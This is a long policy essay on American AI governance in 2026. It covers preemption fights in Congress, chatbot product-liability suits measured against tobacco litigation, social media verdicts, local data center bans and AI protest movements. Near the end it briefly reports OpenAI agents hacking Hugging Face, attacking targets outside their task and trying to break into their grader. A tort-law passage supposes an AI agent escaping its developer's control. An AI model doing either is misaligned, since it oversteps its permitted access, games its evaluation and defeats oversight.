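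There is good evidence that AI money had become embarrassing, since candidates attacked it and some donors and employees didn't want to be associated with it. The evidence that it made anyone lose an election is weak. AI remained a minor issue for most voters, ranking 29th of 39 in a survey that Rogelberg cites, although no issue had gained more importance. Embarrassment can still limit an industry's influence if donors stop giving and politicians don't want their support, but it does so mainly in public contests. When Hochul's office negotiated the amendments to the RAISE Act, for example, nobody had to defend AI money in a campaign.

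### Federal bills after the election

Congress had passed no general AI safety law by early December 2026, and any bill still unfinished when the new Congress begins in January will have to be reintroduced. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects states to keep making different rules but thinks the election could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight.

Preemption is still the hardest issue. Steve Scalise, the Republican majority leader in the outgoing House, told CNBC that overriding state laws would be "the foundation of anything we do". Ted Lieu, a Democrat who helps lead his party's work on AI in the House, said members of both parties disapproved of "preempting with nothing". He also pointed out that many Democrats had recently supported a children's online safety bill that set a federal minimum.

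Democrats will choose which bills come to a vote, but Trump can veto them, so a new law will probably need Republican support. Democrats also disagree among themselves. Lasher wants aggressive federal regulation, and Abdul El-Sayed, who won Michigan's Senate seat, called during his campaign for a ban on superintelligent AI. A federal minimum that states could exceed might satisfy Carson and many of the other critics of the Obernolte-Trahan draft. But companies would still have to follow different rules in different states, and Leading the Future and Scalise want a federal law mainly to create a single national rule.

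## Lawsuits as a substitute for regulation and a cause of it

Someone who thinks a chatbot has injured her can sue its maker without waiting for Congress to act, and her lawsuit can serve some of the same purposes as regulation. During pretrial discovery, the company must hand over internal emails and test results that it would never publish. If she wins, the court sets the damages the company owes, and insurers may then charge careless companies more or refuse to cover them. A settlement can require the company to change its product, in terms that a judge can enforce.

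Lawsuits also get around the free-rider problem Olson described. A lawyer who will receive a third of any award has good reason to spend her own money on a case for people who would never have formed a lobby. Courts can act quickly too. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI because she feared her ex-boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. According to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, the judge kept his account blocked and ordered OpenAI to give her lawyers his chat logs within eight days of her filing suit.

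Most lawsuits take much longer. Americans sued cigarette companies for forty years before they got anything.

### How tobacco companies lost

In January 1964 the US Surgeon General reported that smoking caused lung cancer in men. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) then announced a rule that would have required every pack and advertisement to warn of death from cancer. The tobacco companies turned to Congress, where legislators from tobacco-growing states had great influence. In 1965 Congress passed a labelling law that required only a caution on packs that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". The law also barred states from requiring any other health warning on packs, and stopped the states and the FTC from requiring warnings in advertisements until mid-1969.

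By Carpenter and Moss's standard, the 1965 law is a good example of capture. The FTC's rule reflected what the expert agency thought the public needed, and Congress moved away from it after the companies lobbied for that change. The main argument against calling it capture is that elected legislators voted for the law openly.

The weak label later helped the companies in court, because they could tell jurors that a smoker had read the warning and chosen to smoke. A second law, passed in 1970, banned cigarette advertisements on television and radio but widened the preemption of state law. In 1992 the Supreme Court ruled that this law stopped smokers from suing over the lack of stronger warnings in advertisements, although they could still sue for fraud. Preemption can therefore block lawsuits as well as state rules, depending on how judges interpret the law's wording decades later.

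Smokers and their families brought more than 800 claims against tobacco companies between 1954 and 1994. They won only two at trial and lost both on appeal. The companies refused to settle, and they spent so much on each case that many opposing lawyers ran out of money.

In 1994 newspapers obtained documents that a paralegal had secretly copied while working for a law firm that represented the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson. In one, from 1963, the company's top lawyer wrote that nicotine was addictive and that the company was therefore in the business of selling an addictive drug. Weeks before the documents came out, the heads of seven tobacco companies had sworn to Congress that they didn't believe nicotine was addictive.

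Mississippi sued that May to recover what it had spent on treating sick smokers, and most other states followed. The companies could no longer win by blaming smokers for choosing to smoke, because the plaintiff was now the state. Minnesota's lawyers also used discovery to get about 35 million pages of company documents, far more than any whistleblower could have taken.

In November 1998 the four largest tobacco companies settled with 46 states. They agreed to pay about $206 billion over 25 years and to continue paying for as long as they sold cigarettes. They also agreed to stop using billboards and cartoon characters in advertising, close the industry's lobbying institute, and put internal documents online. A state could take a company back to court for breaking these terms, so the settlement let states oversee the companies through a contract.

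The settlement also had features of regulatory capture. The payments rose and fell with cigarette sales, which gave state governments a reason to want people to keep smoking. States also risked losing money unless they required smaller companies that hadn't signed to set aside a sum for every cigarette they sold. This requirement protected the large companies from cheaper rivals, much as Stigler would have predicted. Still, the large companies raised prices to cover the payments, and higher prices discourage smoking. The share of high school students who smoked fell from 36% in 1997 to 20% in 2009, though taxes and advertising campaigns also contributed.

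The FDA tried to regulate cigarettes in 1996, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that Congress hadn't given it the power. Congress granted that power in 2009. Philip Morris, which sold about half of America's cigarettes, supported the bill, while competitors called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act" after Philip Morris's best-selling brand. The competitors had some basis for the name, because limits on advertising make it harder to win customers from the market leader, and cigarettes already on sale in February 2007 could stay on the market without the approval that new ones need.

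The 2009 law created strict oversight of new products, and the FDA has refused to authorise hundreds of thousands of flavoured e-cigarettes. It gave the FDA much weaker power over existing cigarettes. The agency can require manufacturers to reduce nicotine but not to eliminate it, and it didn't propose a limit until January 2025. The tobacco industry had lost the public's trust, but it didn't get a regulator until 45 years after the Surgeon General's report, and the terms suited its largest company.

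### Chatbots in court

In October 2024, Megan Garcia brought the first prominent lawsuit over a death linked to an AI chatbot. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had killed himself after months of using Character.AI, an app for talking with fictional characters. Garcia sued its maker, Character Technologies, the company's two founders, and Google, which had rehired them.

The case depended on whether a chatbot is a product. Someone injured by a defective product usually has to prove that the defect caused the injury, but not that the maker was careless. Courts have generally applied this rule to objects such as cars, and not to services or the ideas in a book. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports that in May 2025 Judge Anne Conway treated the app as a product where Garcia's claims came from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within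 the app". That distinction is between a design that keeps a child talking and the words on the screen, though the two are hard to separate in a chatbot.

Character Technologies also argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output. Conway was "not prepared" to call that output speech "at this stage", according to the Free Speech Center, but she let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, calls her analysis cursory and notes that courts have rejected similar claims against other media for decades. Conway also thought Google could be liable as the maker of a component, according to the law firm Winston & Strawn (2025).

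No higher court has reviewed Conway's reasoning in that case. She refused to allow an early appeal, and the companies agreed to settle in January 2026. She then dismissed the lawsuit and gave the parties 90 days to complete the deal or reopen the case (JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026)). ABC 17 News reports that the defendants also settled four cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, and that the terms weren't immediately available. A private settlement can compensate a family, but unlike the tobacco settlement, it may reveal nothing about what the company knew.

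Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. Investors had valued it at more than $1 billion, but in early December a buyer won its platform at auction for a little over $32 million, subject to court approval. People with unsettled claims against the company must now compete with its other creditors for payment. Forty-two attorneys general had objected to a sale of users' chats, and the company says it won't transfer the accounts or data of users under 18.

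OpenAI faces many more cases. Matthew and Maria Raine sued it in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son, Adam, killed himself. They alleged that OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. OpenAI responded that ChatGPT had urged Adam more than 100 times to seek help and that he had broken the company's terms of use. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains that the Raines call ChatGPT defective because it was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect.

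Seven more lawsuits followed in November 2025. In one, the parents of Zane Shamblin accuse OpenAI of designing ChatGPT to stay engaged with suicidal users. They say ChatGPT told their son it was handing him over to a human when no human was there (McGuireWoods, 2025).

In February 2026 a judge agreed to put twelve of the California cases before a single trial judge and paused them until that judge took over. OpenAI supported the move and Matthew Raine opposed it (San Francisco Superior Court, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). In August the new judge was still approving the plaintiffs' lead lawyers (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026).

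Whether ChatGPT legally counts as a product could decide these cases. OpenAI calls it a "software based service" in court filings quoted in The National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). If the judge agrees, the families may have to prove that OpenAI was careless.

People have since sued over other kinds of harm:

- **A killing.** In April a federal judge refused to pause a case about a man who killed his mother and then himself (Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026).
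- **A mass shooting.** A woman says ChatGPT encouraged the gunman who attacked Florida State University in 2025. OpenAI replies that it couldn't have known what he planned (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).
- **Medical advice.** The parents of a woman with epilepsy say she died after ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing her medication (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*).

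State governments are suing too. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and its attorney general has also opened a criminal investigation of the company (Rinkerman, 2026). Eight more states sued on October 14. Seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans, so the president's campaign against state AI laws hasn't stopped officials in his own party from using older laws against AI companies.

*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety. States can often win a deception case without proving that the product injured a particular person, which avoids the hardest part of the families' cases. The states' evidence includes OpenAI's unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research. The states also raise the danger of "rogue" AI agents, and Iowa makes a separate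 claim about how OpenAI tested its agents. The claims about agents come closest to the risks that frontier safety laws address.

Some lawsuits against AI companies are not about safety. Authors have sued over the use of their books as training data, and in January a judge ruled that a jury should hear Elon Musk's claim that OpenAI had betrayed its charitable mission (Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*, 2026). Both are signs that people dispute how these companies gained their power.

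### What jurors thought of social media companies

Social media companies went before juries in 2026, while Congress was still debating the Kids Online Safety Act. To get around Section 230, the plaintiffs' lawyers based their claims on features the companies had designed, such as autoplay, rather than on what users had posted. ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) describes this approach, which resembles the one Garcia used against Character.AI.

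| Date in 2026 | Case | Result |
|---|---|---|
| March 24 | New Mexico against Meta, over harm to children | $375 million penalty |
| March 25 | A young woman against Meta and YouTube, in Los Angeles | $6 million in damages |
| August 26 | 52 attorneys general against Meta | Settlement of up to $17.1 billion |
| September 25 | New Mexico against Meta, over its public statements | Jury found 26 of 29 statements deliberately deceptive |
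| October 21 | Penalty in the same New Mexico case | $25 billion |
| November 2 | Second Los Angeles trial | Last defendant settled during jury selection |

The Los Angeles jury sided with the young woman on every question by ten votes to two, according to Good Morning America. One juror told reporters that Mark Zuckerberg had changed his testimony "back and forth", and that the jury had wanted the companies "to feel it" (The Standard). But the jurors deliberated for almost two weeks, based the young woman's compensation on an average salary, and cut the period it covered from 60 years to 40. They set punitive damages at $3 million, the same as the compensation (Mealey's, *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In 'Addiction' Trial Against Meta, YouTube*, 2026), although jurors seeking revenge could have asked for much more.

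The second New Mexico jury was also selective, clearing Meta on three statements. Distrust may have mattered mainly when jurors had to decide whether an executive was telling the truth. Two juries and a few interviews are weak evidence about jurors in general, and the case against Meta may have been strong enough to persuade people who started with no opinion of the company.

The size of a penalty can depend on how jurors count violations. *Eight Years On, Cambridge Analytica Scandal Catches Up With Meta* (Hendrix, 2026) explains that the New Mexico jury counted 2.1 million violations, roughly the state's population, for each of 11 statements in major news outlets. It counted about 1.39 million for each of 15 statements in the company's own channels. The total was nearly 44 million, so the $25 billion penalty was about $570 per violation. Meta says it will appeal, and both Meta and YouTube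 have appealed the Los Angeles verdict.

The settlements may be better evidence of how companies expect juries to see them. Meta settled with the 52 attorneys general less than ten days into a trial that Law360's *Stakes Are High In Meta Bellwether Social Media Trial* had said could be worth a trillion dollars. Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026) reports that thousands of other lawsuits against social media companies are pending.

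*What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) describes terms that resemble a regulation. Meta must limit teenagers' use at night, hide the number of likes from them by default, and learn to tell children, teenagers and adults apart. An independent auditor will have access to Meta's staff, systems and internal documents. Meta and a committee of attorneys general choose the auditor together, whereas under the Illinois AI law the company chooses alone. But the auditor's recommendations don't bind Meta, the public probably won't see the reports, and Meta can keep endless scrolling.

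About $5 billion of the money depends on whether TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept similar duties and payments. Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) urges TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same measures, because restricted teenagers "simply move to another" app. The point is fair and also serves Meta's interests. The tobacco companies had the same reason in 1998 to want their smaller rivals to bear similar costs.

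### From lawsuits to laws

Garcia testified to a US Senate subcommittee in September 2025 and attached filings from her case as exhibits (Garcia, 2025). Six weeks later the subcommittee's chairman, Josh Hawley, introduced a bill with Richard Blumenthal to ban AI companions for minors.

California acted sooner, and a lawsuit helped produce its law. Senator Steve Padilla introduced SB 243, a bill on companion chatbots, three months after Garcia sued, and Garcia campaigned for it. The governor signed it in October 2025, less than two months after the Raines sued, and it has applied since January 2026. Operators must have a procedure for dealing with suicidal users. At least every three hours, they must also remind users they know to be minors that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. The law makes further lawsuits easier by letting people injured by a violation sue for at least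 $1,000 each time, a right that California's frontier safety law doesn't give.

The complaints gave legislators chat logs, dates and a parent willing to testify, though many legislators already worried about children and technology and might have acted on news reports alone. Companies also changed their products before any jury had heard a case. OpenAI introduced parental controls a month after the Raines sued, and Character.AI stopped open-ended conversations for users under 18 in November 2025.

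Laws that begin with lawsuits tend to cover harms that have already happened, because those harms have victims who can sue and testify. For example, the parents of a teenager who died can go to court and then to the Senate, but an engineered pandemic that hasn't occurred has no victims to do so.

### Harms too large for a lawsuit

Lawsuits can prevent a catastrophe only if the threat of being sued makes a company careful beforehand. That threat weakens when the damage would exceed what the company owns. Suppose a developer has $50 billion in assets and a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $1 trillion in harm. Removing that risk is worth $1 billion to society. But the developer can't lose more than its $50 billion, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it a reason to spend at most $50 million. It would turn down a $200 million safety measure that removed the risk, even though the benefit to society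 would exceed the cost.

It would also be hard to prove that an AI model caused a biological attack. The attacker might have used three models, a textbook and a friend's advice to make the weapon, and a developer could argue that the attack would have happened without its model. In an epilepsy patient's case, by contrast, the chat log may show exactly what ChatGPT advised.

Legislators could make developers buy insurance. An insurer that would have to pay for an accident has reason to inspect the company beforehand, as the nuclear industry's own insurer came to do. But insurers need to be able to estimate the risk, and they can go bankrupt. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policies for American insurers, gave them optional wording that excludes generative AI from coverage. Even for nuclear accidents, federal law caps the industry's total liability at about $16 billion. Compulsory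 insurance would make developers more careful about accidents up to the size insurers can cover, but would do little about larger ones.

The law professor Gabriel Weil makes a bolder proposal in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He would make companies pay punitive damages for near misses, based on the disaster they risked. Suppose an AI agent escapes its developer's control and does $2 million of damage, and one such escape in 10,000 would cause $1 trillion in harm. The expected cost of the catastrophe is $100 million per escape, so a court would add that sum to the $2 million. By the time 10,000 escapes had made a catastrophe likely, the developer would have paid $1 trillion in punitive damages, enough to cover the harm.

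The calculation depends on the one-in-10,000 figure, which nobody knows how to measure. Jurors who distrust AI companies might accept a frightening estimate too easily. The award is also 50 times the actual damage, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation would rarely be constitutional. Legislators would probably have to write a new law to allow such an award, and judges might still strike that law down. Usually, no one would have grounds to sue over a near miss that hurt nobody.

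Lawsuits can make a company less safe if its staff stop writing down what worries them. Tobacco companies sent sensitive research through their lawyers so they could claim it was confidential. In 2025 former Meta researchers told the Senate that company lawyers had interfered with research on children's safety, which Meta denied. The states suing OpenAI now cite its admissions about the agents that hacked Hugging Face, and other developers may conclude that admitting nothing carries less legal risk.

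Aviation law offers a partial remedy. American investigators publish detailed reports on plane crashes, but lawyers can't use those reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. Legislators could treat reports of AI incidents the same way and punish companies that fail to keep records. Injured people would lose some evidence, though they could still demand the company's original documents, as Minnesota did.

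## Protest, and why it reaches data centers before AI models

People who haven't been injured by AI usually can't sue an AI company, but they may be able to vote against its data centers, the warehouses of computers where companies train and run AI models. In 2026 Americans did this in dozens of towns, and they almost always won.

### The votes of 2026

The first vote was in Port Washington, a small city in Wisconsin, where residents decided in April by 2,710 votes to 1,371 that city leaders must get voters' approval before offering large developers a common type of tax break (Ballotpedia, *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*). The measure was a response to a $15 billion project for OpenAI and Oracle, but came too late to affect that project (Krawczyk, 2026, *Data centers are on the ballot in 2026*).

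Monterey Park, a city near Los Angeles, voted in June on whether to ban data centers permanently. *California city on track to pass ballot measure banning data centers* (Baustin, 2026) reports 86% support for the ban in the early count. The developer had already abandoned the proposal that started the dispute.

On November 3, voters sided against data centers in 40 of 41 local votes. Bonatesta (2026) confirms this count in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, using records from Ballotpedia, which tracks American elections. The 40 results differ greatly in legal force, and nine have none.

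| Effect of the vote | Measures |
|---|---|
| Banned all data centers | 5 |
| Banned some, such as those above a certain size | 12 |
| Paused development for six months | 3 |
| Set conditions, such as zoning rules or voter approval | 5 |
| Refused rezoning or another step towards a project | 6 |
| Expressed an opinion only | 9 |

The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposal to require an independent technical review and a public hearing for large projects. The vote was 325 to 105, and the mayor disputes that it was simply about data centers (Greenwood (2026), in *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*). Including six votes earlier in the year, the side that wanted limits won 46 of 47 (McCauley (2026), in *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*).

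Residents often force ballot votes on data centers where a project has already made them angry, so the results may exaggerate opposition elsewhere. But *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites an NBC News exit poll in which 76% of voters said they would oppose a new data center in their community. In the same poll, 56% called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The 56% figure is less reliable, as are answers to other questions that bring up AI before the respondent does.

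Local governments acted even where nobody held a vote. Chang (2026), in *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans*, counts more than 300 temporary or permanent bans between 2023 and June 2026, most of them from 2026. Scripps News' *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026) reports that nearly 500 towns, cities and counties had one by October. Some now pass restrictions before any developer has proposed a project, according to Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026).

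Officials who supported data centers often lost office. Voters in Festus, Missouri, removed every incumbent on the city council after it approved a $6 billion project. Voters in Piqua, Ohio, recalled their mayor and two commissioners over a data center for Meta.

### Why the anger reaches buildings first

A data center is in a fixed place, so the people who live near it can identify and meet each other. Each of them also has a lot to lose from noise, dirty air or a higher electricity bill. Olson's free-rider problem is therefore much weaker for them than for the wider public.

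Local campaigns against data centers also need few people to force a decision. In Clarksville, Arkansas, residents collected 425 signatures to force a vote on up to $50 billion in data center bonds. A referendum in Wilmington, Ohio, needed 1,122 valid signatures, while a proposed statewide ban in Ohio needed 413,487.

Opponents of a new AI model have none of this. A company can release one to hundreds of millions of people without a public hearing, and the risk doesn't appear on anyone's monthly bill. A resident who fears that AI will take her job or escape human control can go to a zoning meeting about a data center, but there is no similar meeting about those fears.

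Where people complain then determines which harm the government regulates. Political scientists call this the choice of venue. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), showed how opponents of nuclear power gained ground by taking the issue to officials who were more willing to listen. A town council has power over land, noise and tax breaks but can't require a safety test for a model, so complaints made there lead to rules about buildings, whatever people's original concerns were. Hollis, Maine, scheduled a December vote on pausing data centers as small as 2,500 square feet, which is about the size of a large house and far too small for training a frontier model.

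New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, was stricter on data centers than on AI models. She had pressed legislators to weaken the RAISE Act in negotiations that few voters followed. In 2026 she ordered a one-year ban on large data centers. *Data center controversies have transformed midterms. Here's where different groups stand* (Levy, 2026) describes the ban as part of a wider shift among governors who had once pursued such projects. She may have had good reasons for both decisions, but voters were paying more attention to data centers.

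Opposition to data centers only partly reflects distrust of AI companies. Voters told reporters that they worried about water, electricity, land and noise (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*), and they might say the same about a large factory. Black environmental organisers had been fighting over utility costs and pollution for years before the data center votes (Mahoney, 2026, *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*). Distrust probably makes these disputes worse, because people who distrust a company are less likely to believe its promise not to raise their bills.

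### Whether blocking data centers makes AI safer

Fewer data centers could slow the training of dangerous models and give regulators more time, but so far local bans have barely reduced computing capacity. In October, the industry research firm SemiAnalysis checked the affected projects one by one. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* reports that about 21 gigawatts of planned capacity was in areas with moratoria, but only about 2.3 gigawatts was likely to be late. Most moratoria didn't cover a project's site, didn't affect the permit it needed, or came at the wrong time to delay it. The firm expected 38 gigawatts to open in 2027, so the delayed capacity equals about three weeks of construction at that rate.

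Data center delays were common before most of the local bans. More than a quarter of the 110 projects due to open in 2025 were late, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026).

State governments could do much more. SemiAnalysis's estimate left out Texas, where Governor Greg Abbott told regulators in September to stop issuing data center permits. He still lost in November to Gina Hinojosa, who had blamed him for the speed of construction and also wants a moratorium. Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen (2026), in *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan*, think 2027's construction is largely safe but call a long Texas freeze the biggest single risk to the American buildout. They expect 62.2 gigawatts in 2028, most of which builders haven't started. Stanciuc cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that states likely to restrict data centers have about 45% of planned American capacity.

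Even a real shortage of computing power might not improve safety. A company without enough computers has to serve fewer customers, train smaller models or do less safety research. OpenAI did not deliver the computing power it had pledged to safety research, which suggests that such research could be cut first.

Developers can also build somewhere else. If a town in Ohio refuses a data center and a county in Indiana accepts it, the model trained there will be just as capable and pose the same risk to people in Ohio. Moving abroad could make oversight harder, because an American agency couldn't carry out the inspections Belfield proposes without the host country's permission.

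Protest may matter more for its effect on political attention than for its effect on construction. Hinojosa's moratorium would last until Texas passed laws on water, electricity, air and property rights. Other states want data centers to pay for their own power or disclose more about their operations. A company could meet all these conditions without testing any AI models, and the protest might then end. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) argues that a pause works only if officials use the time to collect data, make projects more transparent and work with companies and residents.

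On the other hand, Kefauver's hearings on drug prices led to a law requiring drug makers to prove that their drugs work. Anger about electricity bills could similarly help pass a law on model testing if somebody has drafted one and can connect the two issues.

### A building ban that ends with a safety law

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have tried to make that connection. The bill they announced in March 2026 would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centers anywhere in the United States. The text in Sanders, in *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, says the ban would last until Congress passed one or more laws to ensure that:

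- the federal government reviews and approves AI products before companies release them;
- workers share in the economic gains, and policies prevent AI from displacing them;
- new data centers don't raise household bills or harm the environment, receive no subsidies, create union jobs, and have the consent of the communities they affect.

The bill also tries to prevent companies from moving abroad. It would ban exports of AI chips and related equipment to countries without comparable laws.

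The first condition is a form of licensing, and it goes much further than the laws in California, New York and Illinois. The ban would also give companies that dislike regulation a reason to help pass a safety law. They usually benefit when Congress does nothing, but under this bill they couldn't expand until Congress acted. The companies with the most computers might be less eager, since a ban on construction would also hold back their smaller rivals.

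The bill has little chance of passing. The Associated Press' *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* described it in March as unlikely to advance in either chamber, and the House version had only nine co-sponsors when Ocasio-Cortez introduced it in June. The bill's conditions are also so broad that many legislators who support one would oppose another.

The bill's presentation has changed too. In March, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, 2026) listed "the future of humanity" among the things that unsafe AI products threaten. The corresponding passage in *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, 2026) refers instead to "long-term economic and social stability", although Ocasio-Cortez still spoke of existential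 harm. The change may be only stylistic, but it fits a campaign driven mostly by concern about household bills and jobs.

### Protest about the models themselves

Far fewer people protest about catastrophic risk from AI than about data centers. PauseAI, which Joep Meindertsma founded in the Netherlands in 2023, wants an international treaty to stop companies from training the most powerful models until they can do so safely and under democratic control. Its members hold legal demonstrations and write to politicians.

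In June 2025 about 60 PauseAI supporters held a mock trial outside Google DeepMind's London office. They accused the company of breaking a promise it had made at a summit in Seoul, because it had released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing a report on the model's safety. Two months later PauseAI published an open letter making the same accusation, signed by 60 British members of parliament. Google said it was meeting its commitments. The campaign got unusual political support for such a small protest, perhaps because it concerned one promise that anyone could check, but it didn't produce a law.

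StopAI, a smaller group in the San Francisco area, wants a permanent ban on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most things people can. Its members practise non-violent civil disobedience, and police have arrested some of them for blocking the entrance to OpenAI's office. In September 2025, one of its founders began a hunger strike of about a month outside Anthropic's office. The protests got press coverage, but neither company stopped developing more powerful models.

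By comparison, the Washington Examiner opinion article *Over 70% of people hate local AI data centers* (2026) cites a count of at least 430 Facebook groups against data centers, with a combined membership of more than 525,000. Some people probably belong to several groups, and joining one takes less effort than protesting outside an office. Still, the difference is large, even though Quinnipiac found substantial support for stopping the development of powerful models. People who want that mostly have no local decision to fight over.

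### Whether radical protest helps moderate groups

Sociologists call the part of a movement with more extreme tactics or demands its radical flank. It could help moderates by making them look reasonable, or hurt them by making the whole movement look dangerous.

In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022), Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested how a radical group affects support for a moderate group in the same movement. They ran two online experiments with 2,772 people, one on animal rights and one on climate change. Participants all read the same description of a moderate group, but the description of a second group varied. When the second group used radical tactics such as destroying property, participants thought the moderate group was less radical, identified with it more and supported it more. Radical demands without radical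 tactics didn't have this effect.

In a British study outside the laboratory, Markus Ostarek and colleagues (2024) found something similar. They surveyed 1,415 people before and after the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted the motorway around London in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth. The increase was small, and the study had no comparison group, so something else could have caused it.

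The radicals themselves usually lose support. In six earlier experiments with 3,399 people, Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff (2020) found that extreme protests, such as blocking traffic or damaging property, made people less supportive of the movement that used them. Both findings can be true if people blame the group that blocked the road and then view a group that didn't more favorably.

Violent protest is much riskier. Omar Wasow (2020) studied Black-led protests in the United States in the 1960s and estimated that violent ones moved 1.5% to 7.9% of white voters towards the Republicans in the 1968 presidential election. Non-violent protests increased the Democratic vote in nearby counties. He used rainfall to separate cause from coincidence, because rain kept people off the streets for reasons unrelated to politics.

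These findings carry over to AI only if people can tell moderate groups from radical ones. Most people have heard of Friends of the Earth, but probably few could name a moderate AI safety group, since many Americans have no opinion even of Sam Altman. In November 2025 OpenAI told staff to stay inside its San Francisco offices after a reported threat from a man who had been involved with StopAI. The group said he had left and restated its commitment to non-violence, but someone who knew nothing about these groups could easily have blamed everyone who warns about AI. Opponents of data centers have the same problem. In April someone fired more than a dozen bullets at the home of an Indianapolis councillor who supported a data center project. The shooter left a note reading "No Data Centers".

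Non-violent disruption is therefore unlikely to help or harm moderate AI safety groups much while so few people have heard of either side. Violence would probably harm them. They also can't count on the data center bans to make an audit law look mild by comparison, because a radical demand alone didn't have that effect in Simpson and colleagues' experiments.

### Coalitions among the critics

Groups worried about catastrophic risk know what they want from a law but have few members, while local campaigners have many members and are feared by politicians, so each could supply what the other lacks. Opposition to data centers has already brought together people who seldom agree. Levy describes conservative ranchers working with environmentalists. Conserve Ohio, a bipartisan group, campaigned for restrictions in ten cities and villages and won every time, according to *Data Centers Were on the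 Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026). Nationally, children's groups, unions and state officials from both parties opposed the failed 2025 attempt to block state AI laws.

But the critics were trying to stop a proposal, so they only had to agree that it was worse than the existing situation, and each could have its own reason. To pass a law, they would have to agree on its contents, and a company could win over some of them separately.

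| Group | What it mainly wants | What could satisfy it without safer models |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours of data centers | Lower bills, clean water, quiet | A company that pays its own power costs, or builds elsewhere |
| Building trades unions | Construction jobs | More data centers built by union members |
| Other unions | Limits on replacing workers | Job guarantees or retraining |
| Child safety campaigners | Protection from harmful chatbots | Age checks and restricted accounts |
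| Catastrophic risk campaigners | Testing and approval before release, or a pause | Nothing, if they hold to their aim |

The sharpest conflict is over construction. Levy reports that union members often defend data centers at council meetings, while technology executives rarely do. A safety group that joined the campaign for a moratorium would make enemies of these union members, who have no obvious reason to oppose model testing. Funding also divides the critics. Anthropic has funded the largest political network for AI safeguards, but it also needs data centers. Stanciuc reports that a 6,400-megawatt site under construction in Texas is meant mostly for Anthropic.

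Companies have already reached an agreement with one group of critics. In January 2026 OpenAI and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, merged their competing California ballot proposals on chatbots for children. Such agreements can protect children, but they may also weaken an ally of the remaining critics.

The groups could cooperate without writing a joint bill. Local campaigners could fight for rules on power and water while safety groups fought for audits, and each could ask its supporters to back the other's bill. Building unions could then support the audits and oppose the moratoria. For this to work, people who turned up to stop a data center would have to stay interested after the developer had left. In Monterey Park, at least, 86% of early votes were for a ban even though there was no longer a project to stop.

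## When the companies themselves ask for regulation

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind said that AI development should slow down. They know more about the danger than almost anyone outside their companies, because they test models long before the public can use them. But people who distrust whoever gives a warning may also distrust the remedy. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing* (2026) quotes two politicians who drew opposite conclusions. Hakeem Jeffries, who leads the House Democrats, wanted Congress to slow development, "as the CEOs have recently acknowledged". Vice President JD Vance felt "a little bit weird" about companies begging for regulation and compared it to a Trojan horse.

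### The months before the call

In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement about AI models that do AI research. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow this research if it became too dangerous. They thought competition made it very hard for any company to slow down alone.

That same month OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. They attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to break into the system grading them. In August OpenAI said it would slow work on its newest model, Astra, because of cybersecurity concerns.

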